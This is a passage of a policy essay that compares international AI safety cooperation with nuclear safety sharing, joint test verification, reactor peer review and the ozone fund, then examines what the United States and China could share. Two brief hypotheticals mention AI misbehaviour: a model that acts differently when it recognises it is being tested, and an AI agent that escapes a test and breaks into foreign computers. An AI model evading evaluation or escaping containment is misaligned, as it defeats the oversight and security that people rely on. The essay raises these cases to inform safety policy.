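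The argument about trust is harder to test. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that common safety measures "build trust across borders" for regulators and businesses, according to the United Nations. If joint funding had a similar effect, countries that funded AI together should later cooperate more on safety. Of the nine countries backing Current AI, only Finland and France signed the Paris Call in November 2026. That is a higher share than for the world as a whole, but France hosted both launches, and friendly governments tend to sign each other's declarations.

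Current AI also brings together countries that had little reason to distrust one another. Neither the United States nor China is a country partner, and Tisné told Kahn that all the other countries have more in common than they think. Building a chatbot together may make it easier for France and Kenya to agree on a test, but it does not give the United States a reason to trust China.

Some funders directly try to give more countries a stake in common rules. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the two AI powers can make AI safer, such as by evaluating models independently or checking that others keep an agreement. The McGovern Foundation has paid the UN's digital office to design centres for narrowing the AI divide, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*.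 A country is probably more likely to defend a rule requiring safety reports if its own experts can read them. Funders could make this link easier to show by recording whether the officials they trained later took part in a joint test or helped write a regulation.

### Objections to funding AI for good

Critics worry that public-interest projects distract from severe risks. They can point to the Paris summit, where Current AI was one of the main announcements and, as Kahn put it, France was trying to frame policy around opportunities rather than only risks. A minister who can announce a new health application may feel less pressure to discuss catastrophic failures.

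Yet France hosted the Paris Call on AI safety and security 21 months later, so its support for public-interest AI did not permanently crowd out support for safety work. The money for each may also come from different budgets. For example, a foundation that works on endangered languages would probably not have given its grant to alignment researchers instead. The objection is stronger where one ministry pays for both from a fixed sum. That ministry's budget would show whether safety work lost money when the public-interest project began.

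Another worry is that such funds speed up the use of technology that is not ready. Even rare errors add up when a service is widely used. Bhashini's online service handles 15 million requests a day, so if one in a million led to a harmful answer, there would be 15 harmful answers a day. If funding doubled its use, the error rate would have to halve to keep that number constant. People in poor communities may also be less able to get compensation when something goes wrong.

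Supporters can reply that people will use AI anyway, and that a version designed and tested locally may replace a worse one. Tisné argues that small, single-purpose models are easier to deploy safely. Joshi wants developers and local organisations to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable in a fragile setting, which would sometimes mean not deploying a system. The supporters' reply is convincing when the new product replaces a riskier one, but not when the fund persuades a clinic to rely on AI for a decision that trained staff used to make well.

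Finally, AI for good can serve as publicity for its sponsors. A company can appear beside presidents, receive credit for a large pledge and gain future customers without making its main products safer. This criticism is more plausible because Current AI's sponsors enjoyed good publicity for over a year between its $400 million announcement and its first $3.2 million in grants.

However, a sponsor's motive does not make a useful data set worse, and funders can give up some of the commercial benefit. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American non-profits, which may use any company's AI tools or none, though the foundation still gets publicity.

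Current AI could publish each year how much every sponsor has pledged and paid. It could also use its grant for audit tools to test its independence. Google and Salesforce help fund Current AI, so the grantee could use the tools on those companies' products first and publish the results even if they were embarrassing.

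## What nuclear safety and ozone protection show

Current AI and the Alignment Project are too young to show what joint funding achieves in the long run. Nuclear safety and ozone protection have much longer records. The United States has shared some nuclear safety methods with rivals since the early 1960s, and richer countries have jointly paid to protect the ozone layer since 1991. How well these precedents apply to AI depends on whether the parties agreed about the danger, could separate the safety measure from the dangerous capability, and could observe compliance, and on how fast the technology changed.

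### Coded locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. Countries have good reason to want their rivals to use these locks, because without them a thief or a disobedient officer could start a war that neither government wants. Even so, the United States has helped some countries with nuclear safety and security technology and refused others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four cases to explain why, using archival records and interviews with nuclear specialists.

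| Country | Period | Technology | Trust built through earlier joint work | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | More | Shared |

The first American locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would learn of them. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could design a lock for their own weapons without either side seeing the other's weapons.

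Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the weapon and connected them to its electronics. Anyone helping another country install one would need to know a lot about that country's weapon and might reveal a lot about American ones.

Much of the necessary skill was also tacit, so engineers sharing a complex safety system had to work alongside its future users, often for months. Ding argues that governments allow this only if they trust the other side not to exploit what it sees, and that scientists build this trust through earlier cooperation.

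Cooperation with Russia fits this argument. American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together in 1988, and after the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian laboratories cooperated to improve how Russia stored and tracked its nuclear material. They agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly exchanged procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. Pakistan received some American help with guarding its arsenal after 2001, but not the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American-made lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

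Ding's study usefully includes two refusals among its four cases, so he can compare the conditions in which sharing happened with those in which it didn't. But the cases differ in many ways besides complexity and trust, and those differences suggest other explanations. The Chinese case has the most detailed record for testing them.

### Why China was refused

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and tried to build cooperation with its Chinese counterpart. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Chinese specialists asked for help with the locks when former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew visited their test site in 1982. The US Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

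The legal objection explains part of the pattern. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, so it could not have stopped the United States from telling the Soviet Union about locks in 1962. Its ban on helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons could plausibly cover Pakistan. But the ban applies to countries that had not tested a weapon before 1967, and China tested one in 1964. Since China and Russia have the same status under the treaty, the law alone cannot explain why Washington later helped Russia but not China.

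Russia may have received more help than China because its weapons and material were in greater danger of theft. After 1991 it had an enormous stock of both and an economy in turmoil. American officials had reason to think that thieves were more likely to steal a bomb's worth of material there than in China. This explanation and Ding's both predict that Russia would get more help, so we cannot decide between them by comparing the two countries. It would be more informative to know whether American scientists started with the Russian sites at greatest risk or with the laboratories they already knew best.

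Hecker's account also complicates the idea of trust, because Chinese and American scientists had plenty of contact. Chinese physicists did research at Los Alamos in the 1980s, and by July 1994 five Chinese specialists had spent long periods at American laboratories learning how to measure and track nuclear material. When Hecker and four colleagues visited the Chinese weapons laboratory that October, they found their hosts open and keen to cooperate on weapons safety.

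Officials in Washington were much less trusting, because they worried about espionage and possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the first joint projects to non-proliferation and protecting nuclear material, and a group from six government bodies supervised every contact. Hecker believes the Americans lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of these controls. He promoted the programme himself, so he may underestimate the risks his critics saw. Still, his account suggests that Ding's argument needs amending, because trust between scientists is not enough unless the officials who approve their work share it.

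Though limited, the programme held five large workshops in its first two years, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. The next year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the resulting scandal ended the cooperation. Official work on nuclear security later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official contacts again, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

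Suspicion was reasonable on both sides, because visitors who come to share safety methods can also gather intelligence. Agnew took pieces of rock home from the Chinese test site for Los Alamos to analyse. Of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990, three worked in intelligence analysis or had ties to it, as Hecker acknowledges.

The word "safety" can also cover several purposes. In 1994 Hecker's Chinese hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer before a test ban took effect. They carried out one during the week of his visit. A history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, describes that test as a demonstration of an advanced warhead that later let China put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 did serve safety, because it used explosives that are less likely to go off by accident. Outsiders have the same difficulty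 telling which purpose the work serves when AI developers say they must train a more capable model to study its risks.

The refusal may not have made a lasting difference. China developed the safer explosives without American help, and Hecker's team thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped with the locks. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits the improvement in American, Russian and Chinese nuclear security to both joint and independent efforts, without saying how much each contributed. Withholding a safety method may only delay its use, but an accident could happen during even a few years' delay.

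### Which AI safety methods resemble the locks

An incident-reporting form or a rule for scoring answers resembles the first locks, because one country can describe it and another can build its own version. Protecting a model from theft resembles the later locks, because an adviser would have to learn where the developer stores the model and who can reach it, information that would also help a thief. Testing a secret model for dangerous abilities raises a similar problem, since the tester learns how advanced the model is.

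People can copy software exactly, which gives AI an advantage over nuclear hardware. A country that publishes its testing program gives others the tool itself. But they still need tacit knowledge. In the Network's first joint exercise, staff from three institutes had to go through code and transcripts together to explain why their scores differed. The institutes belonged to friendly countries, and the model was already public. Rivals could work the same way on an openly available model, where neither has much to hide, without involving their own frontier models.

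If Ding is right about trust, governments that expect to need complex cooperation later should let their scientists start working together early, on something harmless. This costs little but is slow. Most of the American and Chinese contacts Hecker describes came before 1994, when the political obstacles were still modest. AI researchers from rival countries may have less time to get to know each other before their governments consider such contacts too risky.

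### Two countries measure the same explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union had earlier cooperated on verifying nuclear tests, a central part of their weapons programmes. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. It stayed unratified for years because three American administrations doubted that remote instruments could show whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

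The two governments preferred different ways of measuring the power of a test explosion. The Americans wanted to lay an electrical cable in the ground within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates how powerful the blast was. The Soviet side wanted to record tremors from many miles away. The cable gives a more direct measurement but brings foreigners to a secret test site. Distant instruments avoid this, but the strength of the tremors they record also depends on the local rock.

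Soviet and American scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and they decided to settle the matter by experiment (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*). Both teams would use their equipment on the same two explosions, one at each country's test site. The governments signed the agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment in May 1988. Technicians from both countries had already started working together in Nevada that April, sharing information and technology (Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

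The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The official aim, stated that day, was to make it easier to agree on effective verification (Reagan Library, 1988). The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The two governments used the comparison to agree on how they would check compliance, and the treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after they signed it (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*).

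This is unusually good evidence of adoption and changed behaviour, because the two governments had refused to proceed until they settled a specific technical question, and they proceeded once it was settled. But it is hard to imagine the experiment taking place if the Soviet government had not already dropped its political objections. With relations improving so fast, the two sides might have found another way to ratify the treaty. The experiment probably made agreement quicker and the checks more credible, but it did not make the governments want to agree.

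People who took part in the experiment also say it built trust. In 2018, scientists at a Russian weapons laboratory wrote to Hecker that it had led to contacts between thousands of people on both sides. These scientists are sincere but not neutral, and neither government officially marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary that year. Friendships between scientists can evidently survive worsening relations between their governments without repairing those relations.

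The most useful lesson for AI from this history is that the two sides tested their instruments together before relying on them, and each could see how the other's method performed in conditions it knew. Rivals could do the same with AI. For example, each could try to detect a large training run in a data centre whose owner has told both what is running there. They could then compare their errors without having agreed on any limit.

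Choosing the limit would be harder. A treaty can cap a nuclear explosion in kilotons, but experts have no comparable number for how dangerous an AI model is. Unlike an explosion, a model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Power companies that inspect each other

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station led companies to share safety practices on a larger scale. Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. They believed they shared responsibility for preventing another accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They also had a commercial reason, because a disaster at one plant turns the public and governments against all plants.

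WANO's main method is peer review. A team of specialists from other operators visits a plant, compares its work with an agreed standard of excellence and reports on its strengths and weaknesses. The reviewers also pass on tacit knowledge and gain some themselves by seeing how another crew solves problems they have at home. According to WANO, plants have generally had a review every four years since the Fukushima accident in 2011, with a follow-up visit two years after each review.

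Every operator of the world's more than 400 nuclear power units belongs to the association, and members completed over 1,000 reviews in 35 years. The reports are strictly confidential. WANO recently added quarterly monitoring based on about 60 indicators that were linked to later trouble in past events and reviews (World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*). One indicator is a growing maintenance backlog, which harms nobody by itself but may be a sign that a plant's management is losing control.

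Nuclear operators have held many peer reviews, but there is comparatively little evidence of what the reviews achieve. They may have improved safety after 1989, but regulators also tightened their rules, and engineers replaced old equipment. Operators had been reviewing each other for about two decades before the Fukushima accident. The decision to hold reviews more often suggests that operators found the old arrangement inadequate, though one accident does not show that the reviews were useless.

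Most available judgements of the reviews come from people involved in them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that one of its directors pointed to the strong commitment to improvement that its review teams find on return visits. Plants seem to act on some of the advice, but managers who know that a team will return have a reason to fix the items on its list, whether or not those items matter most.

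GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed participants in a related system in which governments review each other's reports on nuclear safety. Of 32 respondents, 30 thought the process was at least somewhat effective at getting countries to describe and acknowledge their problems. Slightly fewer, 26, thought it helped to improve accuracy. The survey measures the quality of the reports and does not show how safe the reactors are.

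Good practices also do not spread automatically, even when they are well known. In *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) compare how Japan, China and South Korea use two such practices: learning from past incidents and training staff systematically. They find that harmonising such practices remains difficult, although all three countries have the same WANO standards to work from.

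WANO reviews plants in different years, so researchers could use its records to compare the number of unplanned shutdowns at recently reviewed plants with the number at similar plants still awaiting review. WANO could publish the overall result without naming any plant.

AI developers could copy several parts of this system. A team from other companies or institutes could visit a laboratory and check how it decides to release a model, who can stop a training run and what happens after an alarm. Developers could also agree on warning signs comparable to the maintenance backlog, such as the number of known safety faults still open or how often managers overrule a safety team. None of this requires reviewers to see how a company trains its models.

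Nuclear power and AI differ greatly in how much companies compete. A power company in Japan rarely competes for customers with one in France, so neither loses much by explaining how it runs a reactor well. AI companies compete for the same customers everywhere, and reviewers from a rival could learn commercially valuable secrets. Using reviewers from a neutral body would reduce that risk, although they might know less about a company's daily work.

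AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors do. A reactor runs for decades, so a team that visits every four years can catch many slow changes. AI companies release new models and revise their safety frameworks far more often than that, and a review could be out of date before the team finished writing it. Quarterly data and short, frequent visits would therefore suit AI better than long inspections.

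### A fund attached to a treaty

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out such gases under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that 197 countries have since joined.

Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone damage and were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers, so they had little reason to accept higher costs. Richer countries therefore agreed to pay, and set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991.

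Developed countries pay into the Fund on a scale based on the one for the UN's budget, so each knows its share in advance. Developing countries receive the money for factory projects, training and advice. The committee that approves projects has equal numbers of donors and recipients, so the donors can't decide alone. Every three years, a panel of technical and economic experts estimates how much developing countries will need to meet their obligations. Governments then negotiate the budget from this report, as the Multilateral Fund explains.

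The Fund covers only a factory's "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to a less harmful substance.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New production line that does not use the harmful gas | $900,000 |
| Part of the price that pays for extra capacity | −$250,000 |
| Savings from cheaper materials | −$150,000 |
| Incremental cost | $500,000 |

The committee can also limit what it pays per kilogram of gas a project eliminates. If this factory used 50,000 kilograms a year and the limit were $8 per kilogram, it would receive at most $400,000 and have to find the remaining $100,000 itself. The limit directs money towards projects that remove the most gas per dollar.

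This calculation partly solves the Fund's additionality problem by deducting what the factory would have bought anyway, such as larger machines. But the Fund still has to assume that the factory would not have switched without help, and owners who expect a grant have a reason to wait for one.

Each government reports annually how much of each controlled substance its country produced, imported and exported. A committee checks the reports and proposes decisions on how to respond to countries that have missed their targets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the parties adopted nine such decisions in November 2025. The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it. A government that leaves therefore risks losing trade as well as grants.

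Scientists can check countries' reports against measurements of the atmosphere. For HFC-23, an industrial by-product and one of the most powerful greenhouse gases covered by the treaty, the two do not match. IISD reported that the mismatch was among the more contentious topics at the 2025 meeting. A year later, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed to encourage voluntary sharing of emissions data and to ask for more scientific analysis, but they did not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations. Even in this case, measurements can reveal a problem years before countries agree on a response.

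### What the money achieved

The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million. From 1994 to 2023, each budget was between $450 million and $573 million, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 rose to $965 million. The twelve budgets total about $6.2 billion, but donors paid less than this because some of the money is counted twice. For example, about $429 million of the 2024–2026 budget came from contributions due in the previous period and other existing sources. The figures in Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* imply that about $526 million was new money from donors.

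The treaty as a whole has worked as intended. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. The original measures may also avert up to 1°C of global warming by 2050, because many of the same gases trap heat.

The Fund's contribution is harder to determine. IGSD (2023), an environmental institute that campaigns for strong action under the treaty, attributes the success largely to the Fund. That is plausible for developing countries, which might have refused to join or missed their deadlines without help. But richer countries paid for their own phase-out, so the Fund does not account for the whole 99.5 percent. The trade restrictions and affordable substitutes also pushed factories to switch.

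An evaluator could separate these effects better by looking at individual industries. If factories that received grants early switched years before similar factories that received them late, the money probably made a difference. If both switched when a cheaper substitute became available, the grants mostly replaced private spending. The same comparison would work for joint AI funds if they recorded when each applicant received help.

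The Fund also had to pay to correct a mistake in the first solution. Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too. Factories that had already switched could then receive money to switch again, under rules set out by the Ozone Secretariat. A fund that closed after one round of grants could not have paid for this second switch. AI safety methods may need similar corrections if a safeguard creates an unexpected problem.

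Early results under the Kigali agreement are good. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and almost all countries met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund approved first-stage plans for 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each. These plans are recent, so they probably explain only a small part of the fall.

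Donors may nevertheless be losing interest. The expert panel estimated that between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion was needed for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations. Governments agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 percent of that estimate. Of this, $360 million is new contributions, which are down by nearly a third from the previous period. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but if many developing countries miss their next targets, the panel's estimate will seem more accurate.

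### What an AI fund could copy

The Multilateral Fund pays countries to do something they have already promised to do. This is its main difference from the public-interest AI funds, whose recipients share no safety obligation, and from the voluntary fund proposed by the UN. Without an obligation, nobody can calculate the extra cost of meeting it, and a donor who stops paying puts no agreement at risk.

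It also matters that governments first agreed in 1987 on what they had to phase out, and then created the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries do it. The UN set its $3 billion target for AI capacity-building before governments had agreed on any duty the money would help them fulfil. That sum equals about eighteen years of the fund's average spending, although computing power costs much more than training refrigerator technicians.

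A modest AI fund could work on the same principle if countries agreed on a few clear duties. For example, they could promise to report serious AI incidents and to test chatbots in their main languages before using them in hospitals. A poorer country could do both without building a frontier laboratory. An expert panel could estimate the extra staff, software and training each country would need. Donors would pay for these, and recipients would submit reports that others could check.

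The method would fit alignment research badly. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so nobody can estimate the extra cost of doing it. When the Multilateral Fund began, engineers had good substitutes for some uses of CFCs and could see how to find others. A research fund has to pay for ideas that may fail, so it cannot promise donors a fixed result for each dollar.

Fixed shares and regular budgets would still help such a fund. They do not remove the temptation to free ride, as the latest Kigali negotiations show, but a government that pays less than its share has to do so publicly. The Alignment Project has neither fixed shares nor a regular budget, and researchers cannot count on a second round of funding.

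### How far the comparison holds

The historical cases meet the four conditions for comparison to different degrees, and frontier AI meets them less well than most.

| Case | Did the parties agree on the danger? | Could they separate safety from dangerous capability? | Could they observe compliance? | How fast did the technology change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Yes, broadly | Easily at first, less so later | Hardly | Over years or decades |
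| Joint Verification Experiment | Enough to set a test limit | Mostly | Yes, with agreed instruments | Slowly |
| Reactor reviews | Yes, after Chernobyl | Mostly | Yes, but only reviewers saw the details | Over decades |
| Ozone protection | Yes, after scientific study | Yes, once substitutes existed | Mostly, through reports and air samples | Slowly enough for long deadlines |
| Frontier AI | Only in general terms | For some methods | Partly, and hardly at all for hidden models | Within months |

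The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions serious and even catastrophic harm, but they have not agreed on how likely such harm is or which models would be too dangerous. In the ozone case, scientists could measure the damage and link it to particular gases. AI's worst possible harms have not happened, so governments have to judge them from tests, small incidents and arguments. A clear accident might bring governments closer together, as Chernobyl did for power companies, but they should not rely on one to reach agreement.

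The gap in speed affects every part of the comparison. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries until 2030 to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an earlier substitute for CFCs, and lets them use a small amount to service old equipment until 2040, according to the expert panel's presentation (TEAP, 2026). Factory owners can plan around these dates, but an AI treaty with a ten-year schedule would name techniques and risks that might be irrelevant before the first deadline. Such a treaty would need expert updates far more often than once every three years.

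Some uses of AI resemble nuclear safety and ozone protection more closely than frontier development does. Hospitals may use the same diagnostic software for years, regulators can see which product they bought, and doctors agree that a missed tumour is harmful. Peer review or a fund to cover extra safety costs might work for such software even if it failed for frontier models. That would help patients, but it would not show that rivals could restrain their race to build the most powerful systems.

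Studying only successful cases would make cooperation look easier than it is. People remember the Montreal Protocol partly because it worked, and many call it the most effective environmental treaty in history. The Joint Verification Experiment is also famous because a treaty followed. A government that studied only these cases would learn what successful cooperation looked like, but not how often similar efforts had failed.

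Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, agreed that biological weapons were abhorrent and promised not to make them, but they created no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. A laboratory that studies diseases to make vaccines can look much like one that studies them to make weapons, just as the same data centre can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Frontier AI may be closer to this case than to ozone protection in how hard it is to observe compliance.

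Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing cases before looking at how they ended. For example, they might list every joint fund attached to an environmental treaty since 1985 and count how many met their targets, how many ran short of money, and how many countries stopped reporting. A similar list of safety exchanges between military rivals would have to include offers that one side refused and talks that ended without a project. Such failures leave fewer records, but researchers need to count them to estimate the odds that a new exchange on AI would succeed.

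## What the United States and China can share

The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so an exchange between them would matter more for frontier AI than any other exchange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research such rivals could share without giving away too much. Its analysis can help judge what the two governments agreed in 2026, when their leaders met three times.

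### What already crosses the border

American and Chinese scientists work together on AI research more than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues find that it has stayed ahead since. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

The last complete year in these data is 2022, so they cannot show how well joint work has survived the more recent rivalry over chips and frontier models. They also cover only published papers. A company may let its staff write a paper with colleagues in Beijing and still keep its best safety methods to itself.

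Companies have cooperated too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced machine learning worldwide. But the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models. American officials worry that cooperation will help a rival in this way.

AI was first on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

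### How safety research can help a rival

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways cooperation on safety could go wrong. It could make AI more capable everywhere, or it could help one rival more than the other. It could also reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid, or give one side a chance to sabotage the other or misuse shared equipment.

The first two dangers arise because so much safety knowledge is dual-use. For example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers to make it less harmful, but this also makes it more useful. Evaluators often need to see the best a model can do before they can judge how dangerous it is, and the techniques they use for this can also improve products. One such technique is to tell the model to think step by step. This instruction improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build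 it into their products. The American team used such a prompt in the Network's pilot and got the highest reading score.

The researchers then rate four areas of technical work against these dangers.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps one rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
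| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid any of the four areas. They find protocols and verification less challenging than the other two.

### Written rules and limited checks

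Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model from theft. They score lowest because they mostly record what both sides already know. Many American developers have published safety frameworks, and a first group of 17 Chinese companies has signed safety commitments issued by a research academy under China's industry ministry. Specialists could compare these documents line by line without seeing any secrets.

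The main difficulty is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese abuse of standard-setting is the exception, but an American official may still suspect that a proposed safety rule is meant to help Chinese exporters.

Verification can be fairly safe because the inspector only needs to confirm or refute a claim. If a developer states that it trained a model on a particular set of data, a verifier only has to check whether that is true, while an evaluator might try to find out everything about the data. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, similarly limited what inspectors could learn. The aircraft carried approved sensors with a fixed resolution, so the observed country knew in advance how much detail they could capture.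 A comparable device in a data centre might report only how much computing power a training run had used.

Such a device would be hard to build without revealing more. Its designers might need detailed knowledge of the chips, and inspectors installing it would see how the owner guards the building. One side could also hide a flaw in the device and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also favour working together from the start, since each country is more likely to trust a tool it helped design.

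Much of the technology for verification is at an early stage. Methods for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended have existed for decades, but they do not yet work on large language models or complex agents. Ways to check how much computing power a developer has used are also immature. The two countries could therefore start joint research on verification soon, but they could not yet rely on verification to enforce an agreement.

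### Why tests and shared computers score worse

A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge about such weapons. It also gives a developer who wants a model with that ability a way to measure progress towards it. Joint testing can require access to the model itself, which the other country's testers might misuse. These dangers are much smaller for a test of whether a model gives false or biased answers, and two countries could write such a test together without access to each other's models.

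Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. A shared computing centre could run large safety experiments, but someone could also use it to train a dangerous model. The partners would, however, be more likely to notice this at a shared centre than at a private one. Open testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, carries much less risk.

The risk therefore varies a lot within each area. A test for bias is probably safer to share than a verification device built into an advanced chip, even though evaluations are rated riskier than verification overall. A government that used the four ratings as a list of permitted topics would reject some harmless projects and accept some risky ones.

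### A judgement about risk alone

The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate how often cooperation leaks secrets or count cases in which it helped a rival. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may mainly reflect Western concerns. Chinese officials might worry less about giving knowledge away than about a hidden flaw in an American-designed device, as Pakistani officials once worried about nuclear locks. Specialists from both countries could rate the same projects separately, then compare their answers. Projects that both groups rated safe would be good candidates for a first exchange.

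The analysis states that it leaves out the benefits of cooperation, which could change the order. Suppose a shared protocol adds 1 unit of risk for a country and brings 2 units of benefit, while a joint evaluation adds 3 and brings 8. The evaluation adds three times as much risk, but its net benefit is five times as large. The Network's joint tests have helped institutes find each other's errors, but nobody has yet shown a comparable benefit from rivals working together on verification.

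### What the two governments wrote down

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

Each government published its own version. The American one is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The two sides probably mean the same thing, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that far surpass humans. If an ordinary chatbot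 helped criminals attack a Chinese hospital, an American official who did not want to discuss the attack could argue that it was not an SI incident.

The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, which suggests that talks had already begun. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that one such discussion took place during trade consultations just before the visit. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council promised it "in November". It is unclear whether officials held a separate meeting that month or treated the leaders' talks in Shenzhen as the exchange.

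The incident channel could be more useful than another exchange of views. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into computers in Shanghai, Chinese engineers would see an attack without knowing whether the US government had ordered it. A quick call could prevent retaliation, and technical details from the developer could help the engineers stop the agent.

For this to work, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, who must call whom, how soon, and what information they must provide. The September texts settle none of these points. Bucknall and colleagues note that any standard for incident reporting would have to specify most of them. Such standards belong to protocols, the area with the lowest risk ratings. A caller could lie about whether an attack was an accident, so the recipient would want evidence, such as records of the agent's actions.

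Responsibility is also divided on the American side. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order from June 2026 has the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead on early access to frontier models. CAISI, the American institute, has separate agreements with developers. If an incident involved a model that officials had examined under the order's classified process, staff might have to decide during the incident what they were allowed to tell Beijing.

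On 29 September, a few days after Xi's visit, Trump and six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" safety accord at the White House. China is not a party to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is a voluntary American arrangement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not evidence of cooperation between the two countries, though its audits might one day produce findings worth sharing with China.

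### What changed in Shenzhen

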